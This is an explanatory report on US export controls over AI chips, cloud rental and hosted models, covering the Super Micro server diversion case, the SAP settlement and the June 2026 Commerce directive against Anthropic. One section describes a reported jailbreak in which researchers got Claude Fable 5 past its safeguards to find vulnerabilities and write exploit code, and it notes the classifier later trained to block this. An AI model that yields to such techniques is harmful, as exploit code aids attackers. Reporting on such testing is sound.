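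A data-centre operator can break the rules long after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster explains that the data-centre requirement covers later changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export. The requirement also applies however small the share of American content, so an American chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign server. The operator therefore could not use the de minimis argument that Applied and Bosch got wrong.

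The knowledge requirement protects operators less than it may seem to, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS also expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including their indirect owners. An operator that ignored signs of a Chinese parent company could not easily plead ignorance, while one that asked the right questions and received forged documents would have a much better defence.

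Exporters may also find it harder now to get honest answers from Chinese distributors. A lawyer told Kharon that exporters could until recently require these distributors to name their final customers, but that this had become "a real tough question" since Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions. Some distributors may still cooperate to keep their American and European suppliers.

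An American AI developer that buys chips for its own data centres in the United States usually needs no export licence. It is at greater risk of breaking the rules if it operates abroad or resells computing power. For such a company, the most likely mistake is probably failing to find out who owns a customer.

### The Super Micro case

The largest known prosecution concerns people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. Each faced three charges: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

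The scheme used a company in Southeast Asia as the apparent buyer, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The manufacturer, which prosecutors did not name, assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records showing the buyer as the final user to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance team.

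The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a definite figure. News reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted technology.

The manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, after the real servers had gone. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this staging to December 2025 and reports that, according to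 the indictment, Sun also lied to the Commerce officer who carried out the inspection.

An outside auditor alone would not have solved this problem. The Commerce officer was independent of the manufacturer, and the group prepared the same deception for that officer as for the company's own auditors. Anyone who only counted boxes and compared serial numbers could have approved the warehouse. Switching on a random sample of servers would have been a much better test, because the replicas did not work.

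Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including one related to obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board, and that Chang has not appeared in court. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial should begin in March 2027. It was postponed from November after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

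Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In August, according to Constantin, the company said that no one in its current senior leadership had known of the scheme and that it was helping the investigation. It also dismissed several employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

BIS could still bring the basic civil charge against the manufacturer. For servers worth $510 million, the maximum penalty would be about $1.02 billion. The company could reply that its compliance team was also deceived, which might reduce the penalty but would probably not defeat the charge. Cadence pleaded guilty even though its sales staff had deceived its compliance team.

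### Other cases, and the missing corporate settlement

Prosecutors have brought several other cases over AI servers and chips. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Shortly before Sun's plea, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of servers to China.

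Companies have faced charges too. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas firm, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. An audit is of little use for a firm at the centre of a smuggling scheme, and makes more sense for a large company whose controls failed and that intends to stay in business.

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, would fit that description better. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC because a chip it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Reuters' sources said the penalty could exceed $1 billion. Kharon's list of BIS settlements from January to April 2026 does not include TSMC, and almost every case on it concerned sales to SMIC.

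Officials may also be slow to pursue companies. House Democrats have asked for records on the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that used Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the case.

BIS does not appear to have settled with any company over diverted AI chips, so there are no audit terms to study. This may be because large export cases take years, rather than because BIS is lenient. Prosecutors often charge individuals first and use their cooperation to build a case against others. Applied Materials settled almost four years after its last charged shipment. Chip diversion in 2025 might not lead to a corporate settlement until 2028 or later.

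### Inspection as a condition of a licence

BIS can ask for an inspection before any violation has occurred. It can refuse a licence unless the exporter and its customer accept certain conditions, including inspections.

The policy for sales to China is the clearest example. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms a month later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

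The policy requires third-party testing. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips perform as the licence application describes. The laboratory may test a representative sample, but it must choose the sample itself. It must also:

- have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there
- have no owner in China or another embargoed country
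- have no financial stake in any party to the sale, apart from its testing fee
- have the expertise to check the chips' processing power, memory and connections

BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. These conditions are much stricter than those for Seagate's external auditor, so BIS can evidently define independence in detail when it wants to. However, the laboratory tests only the product and does not examine the exporter's records or how the customer uses the chips.

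The policy also requires customer checks, but these rely mainly on paperwork. The customer describes how it screens its own users and protects its site, and the exporter passes this description to BIS. The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located in, or have owners in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. It must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no prohibited organisation will get remote access to them. If the customer rents out computing power, the policy also limits the transfer of model weights trained on the chips.

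No outsider has to verify these statements about the customer. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which could include a visit, though it doesn't promise one. The Super Micro case suggests that the customer statements are the weaker half of the policy, because the alleged scheme depended on false ones and a US laboratory test would have found nothing wrong with the servers.

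Other conditions protect American buyers. For each chip model, the total processing power exported to China cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.

### Approved data centres

BIS can also approve a foreign customer in advance under its "validated end-user" programme, which lets exporters supply that customer with specified goods without applying for a licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the programme to data centres in 2024.

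The programme offers approved data centres faster deliveries. In exchange, they have to report to BIS and accept reviews by US officials, who may visit the site. This comes closer to continuous oversight than Seagate's or Cadence's audits, because government staff rather than the company's own can examine the operation without first alleging a violation. An inspector could check whether the chips are still there and whether the users match those the operator declared.

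The January 2025 framework would have made such approvals much more important. "Universal" status, one of its two classes of approved operator, would have allowed companies from the United States and certain allies to build data centres in many countries under one authorisation. Because licences would have been required almost everywhere, large cloud providers would have had a strong reason to apply and accept the conditions.

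The November 2026 rule removed most of that framework, including the worldwide licence requirement. The 2024 programme predates the framework and may well outlast it, but approval under the programme is now less useful. For example, an American cloud provider building in Malaysia already benefits from the exception for US-owned customers. Foreign companies in countries that still require licences have the most to gain from approval, so the programme is unlikely to bring inspectors into the leading American AI developers.

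Approval can also end. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences for chipmaking tools after their validated end-user status expired. Annual licences are less convenient for companies, but they let BIS add conditions or demand new information each year.

Licence conditions have a firmer legal basis than audits in settlements, because Congress gave BIS the power to require licences. But they bind only companies that need a licence, so if BIS relaxes a control, it also loses the inspections that came with that control.

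### Proposed chip location checks

Some members of Congress want to use technology to detect diversion. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had been diverted. The House has passed a separate bill on chip rental, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl.

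One way to verify a chip's location is to send it a coded message that only that chip can answer and measure how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a server in Singapore proves the chip is within a certain distance of Singapore. A slow reply is less informative, because a congested network can also cause delays.

Such a check could have exposed the warehouse of dummy servers, because a plastic or metal replica cannot respond to a coded message, whatever serial number is on its case. Auditors could also use the responses as evidence that did not come from the company itself, which would make even an internal audit more reliable.

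A location check would not work on a chip kept offline, although a long period without a response could justify an inspection. Nvidia has objected to more intrusive ideas, such as remote "kill switches", because hackers might exploit them. That objection applies less to a location check, which need not let anyone disable the chip, but any new function adds some security risk.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A server could remain in an approved data centre in Malaysia, pass every check and be used full-time to train a model for a company in China. An inspector would need the operator's customer records to detect this.

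## Cloud providers: remote access and the SAP settlement of 2021

In April 2021 the German software company SAP admitted that users in Iran had downloaded its products more than 25,000 times and had used its American cloud services. SAP's settlement is the closest precedent for one with an AI company that serves customers online. BIS required three internal audits. It charged SAP only over the downloads, because letting a foreigner use a computer remotely is generally not an export. Chinese companies could rent AI chips that they were not allowed to buy for the same reason.

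### What reached Iran

SAP sells business software that customers run on their own computers, and cloud services that run on SAP's own. The Department of Justice (2021) set out the facts in a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps its promises.

Between 2010 and 2017, users in Iran downloaded SAP software, upgrades and patches 25,354 times. Fourteen front companies accounted for 24,634 of these downloads. They were registered outside Iran but under Iranian control, and they bought from SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The other 720 downloads came from 31 customers, mostly multinationals that had lawful business elsewhere but had also used the software in Iran.

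About 2,360 people in Iran also used cloud services run by American companies that SAP had bought since 2011. These companies provided online tools for tasks such as purchasing, personnel management and travel expenses.

Some managers knew what was happening. The Treasury's sanctions office reports that SAP staff once travelled to Iran to secure sales (OFAC, 2021). Some resellers advertised their Iranian business ties on their websites. Starting in 2011, whistleblowers reported sales to front companies, but SAP did not examine the resellers on site until late 2017.

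The number of downloads was a poor indicator of how much a customer paid. The charging letter attached to BIS's *Order Relating to SAP SE* lists one front company that paid about $35,000 and made 5,783 downloads, and another that paid about $2.3 million and made 848. An auditor who checked only the customers with the most downloads could have missed the one that paid the most.

Three agencies settled with SAP, each over a different part of the conduct:

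| | Justice Department | BIS | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | All the downloads and the cloud use | Downloads by the 14 front companies | 182 sales of software licences and maintenance, and eight of cloud subscriptions |
| Period | January 2010 to September 2017 | December 2009 to September 2019 | June 2013 to January 2018 |
| Amount | $5.14 million | $3.29 million | $2.13 million, covered by the other two payments |

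SAP therefore paid $8.43 million, about 1.6 times the $5.14 million it had earned from the illegal business.

### Four audits that SAP did not act on

SAP's internal auditors identified the main weakness in 2006, when they reported that SAP did not check which country a download was going to. They warned that the company risked breaking US export controls and sanctions, and recommended tools to locate users. Audits in 2007, 2010 and 2014 also found gaps, and the 2014 audit recommended blocking internet addresses in embargoed countries.

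The reports went to senior managers, including board members and the American lawyer responsible for export controls, but SAP did not block such addresses on its download site until July 2015. The American company that delivered many of the downloads had been able to screen locations for years but did so only intermittently. After 2015, some front companies still got around the block by making their downloads appear to come from another country.

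SAP handled its cloud businesses similarly. Before it bought these companies, its lawyers found that they lacked comprehensive export controls, and later audits confirmed it. SAP let them keep operating separately and left compliance to a small American team. OFAC found that the team had neither the resources nor the authority for the job, and that some of the cloud businesses resisted because they saw no need for sanctions compliance. SAP did not properly address the problem until September 2017.

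The SAP case complicates the argument for outside auditors. SAP's own staff found the problem and reported it to people who could have fixed it, so an outsider giving the same report to the same managers might have achieved no more. SAP's audits needed a reader outside the company, and the 2021 settlement provided one by requiring SAP to send its later audits to the government.

OFAC also counted the old audits against SAP, treating the company's failure to act on them as "reckless disregard" for sanctions, even though it classed the case as non-egregious and imposed less than 4% of the maximum penalty. A company that ignores an audit it commissioned may end up worse off than one that never had an audit. That gives companies a reason to fix what auditors find, but it might also tempt some to avoid audits.

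### Disclosure and the settlement's audits

SAP disclosed possible sanctions violations to the Justice Department and OFAC on 8 September 2017. It prepared a separate disclosure to BIS four months later. The Justice Department gave SAP full credit for disclosure and cooperation, and took only the revenue from the illegal business. SAP had spent more than $27 million on better compliance, over three times what it paid the agencies. It deactivated thousands of cloud accounts in Iran and hired about 15 compliance specialists.

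Prosecutors cited this work when they decided that SAP did not need a monitor, much as they later did with Cadence. But according to OFAC, one of SAP's own reforms was to have a third-party auditor review the resellers' proposed sales.

The BIS order required "three internal audits" and did not require an outside auditor for any of them, although the law firm Dechert's *U.S. Government Targets Foreign Cloud and Software Service Provider* calls them "independent".

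| | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | The year before the order | The first year after it | The second year after it |
| Report due | 29 October 2021 | 29 October 2022 | 29 October 2023 |

If an audit found an actual or potential violation, SAP had to send BIS the export records and a detailed plan for correcting the problem. The plan mattered because of how SAP had treated its earlier audits. SAP could lose its export licences if it missed an audit, but the order included no suspended export ban.

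SAP also had to give prosecutors each audit report when it sent it to BIS, and the prosecutors could share it with other agencies. For three years, a senior executive had to certify under penalty of perjury that SAP was complying with the agreement. SAP had to audit any company within 60 days of buying it and report any export violations within five business days of finishing the audit. This term responded to SAP's neglect of export compliance at the cloud businesses it had bought, and AI companies that buy smaller firms could face the same requirement.

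As in the other BIS cases, the audit reports are not public. The prosecutors could have extended their agreement to April 2025 at the latest, so it must have expired by then.

In more recent settlements, Exyte and Bosch reported themselves and avoided audits. SAP also reported itself, but BIS still ordered three audits. The warnings SAP ignored may explain the difference, or BIS may have been stricter in 2021. An AI company that reports its own violations may therefore still face audits.

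### Why renting a computer is not exporting it

BIS's charge described only software that customers installed on their own premises. The eight cloud sales appear in OFAC's case. BIS did not explain why it left them out, but the two agencies enforce different laws. BIS enforces the EAR, which control items, while OFAC enforces the Iran sanctions, which prohibit Americans from supplying services as well as goods. It therefore didn't matter in OFAC's case whether any software left the United States.

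*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the 2018 statute behind the EAR authorises controls on the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Osaka, it sends data and receives results, but the chips stay in Japan. If the company receives no controlled software or technology, nothing on the control list has gone to China.

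The difference may also have narrowed SAP's audits. BIS told SAP to assess its compliance with the EAR comprehensively, but that assessment would not necessarily cover cloud services that broke only the Treasury's rules.

BIS has been trying to fit cloud computing into these categories since 2009, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In an advisory opinion that January, it treated supplying computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, as long as the supplier did not also send the customer controlled software or technology. The opinion made sense for ordinary business computing, but a company that wants to train an AI model can get most of the benefit of owning chips just by having access to them.

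The Iran sanctions' general ban on services filled this gap in SAP's case, but no such ban applies to China. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia and the Middle East could therefore install American chips and rent them to Chinese customers, which Freshfields describes as a growing business. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that House Democrats have asked about, sold such access.

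### The May 2025 statement on AI training

BIS tried to restrict some of this business without calling rental an export. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The statement relied on existing rules against helping foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence.

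The statement covered three situations. An exporter might need a licence to send chips to a data centre that would train models for such a company. A data centre that already had chips might need a licence before using them for this training, because a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country can count as a transfer. Americans might also need a licence to support the training, wherever the chips were.

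In each situation, the licence requirement depended on knowledge that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that the customer was Chinese was not enough. The test is hard to meet because one general-purpose model can serve a bank, a laboratory and an intelligence agency, and a customer with military plans is unlikely to disclose them. Awareness that such a use was highly probable would count as knowledge, but BIS would still need evidence about the model's purpose.

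In guidance issued the same day, BIS listed warning signs that should prompt further checks, including a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls and a data centre that could not confirm it had the power, cooling and space to run them. These signs are better for detecting a false buyer than a genuine data centre with a troubling customer. A well-equipped operator could pass both checks and still be training a model for a Chinese military contractor.

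The November 2026 rule depends on who the customers are and whether they get more than 12 million TPP, both of which an examiner can check from business records. It therefore largely avoids the question of purpose, though the older test still matters below the threshold.

The November rule still depends on chips being moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to exports, re-exports and transfers involving "overseas data centers". A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so renting it to a Chinese company appears to fall outside the rule. The rule could therefore leave out much of American cloud providers' capacity.

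### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would close that gap by letting BIS control remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, after a committee approved it 51 to 0. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition covers only use that the Commerce Secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

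The bill would ban nothing until BIS wrote rules specifying the items, customers and uses covered. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could then issue licences for remote access and impose penalties for violations. A cloud provider could face a civil case over access alone, and BIS could settle it on terms including an audit of customer accounts.

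The definition includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower standard than the knowledge that the November rule requires, so a provider that carelessly failed to notice a Chinese parent company might be liable. The bill does not change the standard for criminal cases.

The bill was still awaiting a vote on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields, the latest account available. Senator Dave McCormick's office announced the Senate version in December 2025 in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, but Freshfields gave this one a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill.

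Supporters' main argument is consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Michael Baumgartner, another supporter, said foreign adversaries might use rented chips for purposes such as surveillance and training models for automated cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to act so that BIS could fully enforce its controls. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also supports the bill, but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

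Huizenga's argument fits current policy less well than it did when he made it on 12 January 2026. Within days, BIS began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case, so Chinese companies can now apply to buy some of the chips that the bill would let BIS stop them from renting.

Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, although 22 members later voted no. One reasonable objection is that it leaves a great deal to BIS, which could regulate access to a wide range of items, according to Freshfields. An engineer abroad who logs in to ordinary design software might need a licence if a future BIS rule were broad enough. The Secretary must first find a serious risk, which limits the power, but the Secretary would also be the official seeking to use it.

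Another objection is that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them. A provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access, while a chip already in Shanghai is hard to recall. If strict rules drive Chinese customers to Chinese providers, American companies lose the revenue and the government loses that view of how much computing those customers use.

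This is a better argument against a total ban than against the bill, since BIS could license rental on the condition that the provider keeps records and admits inspectors. It also assumes that providers know who their customers are, but SAP did not know this for years.

### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to make foreign resellers do the same. The American companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

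The proposal was based on two executive orders. The identity checks came from one that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training came from a Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

In June 2026, two House members introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, which suggests that no general reporting duty was in force at that time either.

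The case for mandatory checks is that a provider can't apply a rule about Chinese ownership without knowing who owns its customers, and voluntary reports would come mostly from providers that already check. But verifying owners is expensive for small providers and requires them to hold sensitive information about many lawful customers. Determined customers could also use a front company with genuine documents, as SAP's Iranian buyers did. Requiring checks only for large clusters would avoid much of the cost, because few ordinary customers rent hundreds of advanced chips.

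The ownership checks that BIS expects under the November rule concern overseas data centres, so they would not replace a general identification rule for providers inside the United States.

### An example: 1,000 chips in Osaka

Suppose a Japanese company owns a data centre in Osaka and obtained its Nvidia H200s lawfully. A customer registered in Tokyo, with a parent company in Shanghai, wants to rent 1,000 of them, which total about 15.8 million TPP.

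As a Chinese-owned company, the customer would need a licence to buy the chips, a requirement that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates to November 2023. Until November 2026 it could generally rent them, unless the data centre knew of a prohibited use. Now the answer depends on a few facts:

| Change in the facts | Likely result for the data centre | Records that would show it |
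|---|---|---|
| None; the data centre knows about the parent and has no licence | Violation | Ownership documents, contract, emails |
| The ultimate parent is in Paris | Lawful | Ownership documents up to the ultimate parent |
| The customer rents 500 chips and is the only one from an embargoed country | Lawful, unless the data centre knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Chip allocations for every customer |
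| The customer rents 500 chips, and another Chinese-owned customer rents 400 | Violation if the data centre knows about both and has no licence | Chip allocations and ownership documents for both |
| The chips only run product recommendations for an online shop | Lawful under the exemption | Contract and job records |
| The customer forged its ownership documents, and careful checks found nothing wrong | Probably no violation by the data centre | Dated notes of the checks |

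The fourth case is the easiest to miss. Each of the two customers is below the threshold, but their 900 chips together come to about 14.2 million TPP. An auditor who reviewed the contracts separately would approve both.

The location screening that SAP adopted would not help either, because the customer's staff may really be in Tokyo. This data centre needs to know who ultimately owns its customers. If a customer buys through a reseller, the auditor would need the reseller's records too.

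The dates in a data centre's records matter as much as the names. If it learned of the Shanghai parent in March and went on supplying the chips until June, its emails from March could show that the later supply was a violation rather than an honest mistake. Payment records could be just as revealing. If the bills of a supposedly independent Tokyo company are paid from Shanghai, that is at least a reason to ask who controls it.

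## Model weights and hosted models: the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that renting out a computer is generally not an export. Customers of a hosted model send requests over the internet and get answers back, so they receive less than someone who rents a chip. The government nevertheless treated their access as an export for 18 days.

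### What export law can reach in a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so developers such as Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to a hosted version.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous content that the model produces, and on any use of the running model. Export law fits the weights best:

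| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A developer copies weights to a server abroad | Yes, and it needs a licence if a control covers those weights |
| A developer in the United States gives weights to a foreign employee | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A model gives a foreign user technical information that is itself controlled | Possibly, because the answer may count as "technology" |
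| A foreign user sends requests to a hosted model | Disputed; BIS's past treatment of cloud services suggests not |
| A developer publishes weights for anyone to download | Published software and technology are outside the EAR |

The second row applies only to staff who can access the weights. A foreign employee who merely chats with the model is in much the same legal position as a customer.

### The January 2025 control on weights

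BIS first put model weights on its control list in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, but companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

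The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the bureau singled out model weights. A model's basic design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but the weights take enormous computing power to produce. Anyone who steals them can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

The control did not apply to openly published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold could rise over time. For example, if that published model had been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence.

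A company could also do some additional training on an open model without coming under the control. According to the National Law Review, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. In the same example, the company could have added up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

These exemptions let a developer avoid the control by publishing its weights for anyone to download, including in China. Few would do this just to avoid a licence application, because publishing the weights gives away much of what the developer has to sell. Requiring a licence for weaker closed models would have achieved little if foreign buyers could download a better model.

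The rule explicitly placed no new restrictions on hosted models. BIS wanted the weights kept in secure places so that people around the world could keep using the models safely. Seventeen months later, the June directive restricted access to hosted models, which BIS had chosen to leave open.

BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026, and withdrew the replacement in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the original rule was still legally in effect. Rozenshtein and other commentators on the June directive were therefore wrong to describe the rule as rescinded.

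That changed in November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the framework in its rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors. BIS no longer appears to have a general licence requirement written specifically for model weights, but it can still impose one on a particular company by letter. The old control may also matter for past exports, because BIS has five years to bring a case. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters to weigh that risk, but it would be awkward for BIS to punish companies for relying on its promise not to enforce the rule.

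### The release and the reported jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

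Before Fable 5's release, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report within three days of the release.

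The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

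Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak was not very dangerous in itself, although Anthropic ran the tests. It does not fully answer the worry that someone might find a worse one. Anthropic had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for now and that broader jailbreaks would probably appear eventually.

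Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic. Commerce had not explained why it acted against Anthropic alone.

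### The 12 June letter and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

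Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. He did not give the evidence behind the decision.

Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its other models running. This also cut off American customers, although the order was about foreigners. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, which was far too little time to check its users' nationalities.

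Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

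More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what tests the department had relied on, whether rival models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

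### The letters of 26 and 30 June

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, though Fable 5 stayed offline. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

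By then Anthropic had been working with officials on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers, and reported that this blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

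On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, this time addressed to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic undertook, and who checks it

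Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments by Anthropic that the 30 June letter identified. Anthropic announced four that were more detailed the same day. The two sets overlap, but only the first set is in the letter.

| Undertaking | Where it appears | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Letter | No checker named |
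| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Letter | The government, as the other party |
| Inform the government of malicious activity | Letter | No checker named; the government relies on Anthropic's reports |
| Give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Anthropic's announcement | Government evaluators, who can run their own tests |
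| Quickly report significant jailbreaks and misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and share threat reports before publication | Anthropic's announcement | Government evaluators for the safeguards, but not for unreported incidents |
| Provide staff, expertise and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | The government partners who receive them |
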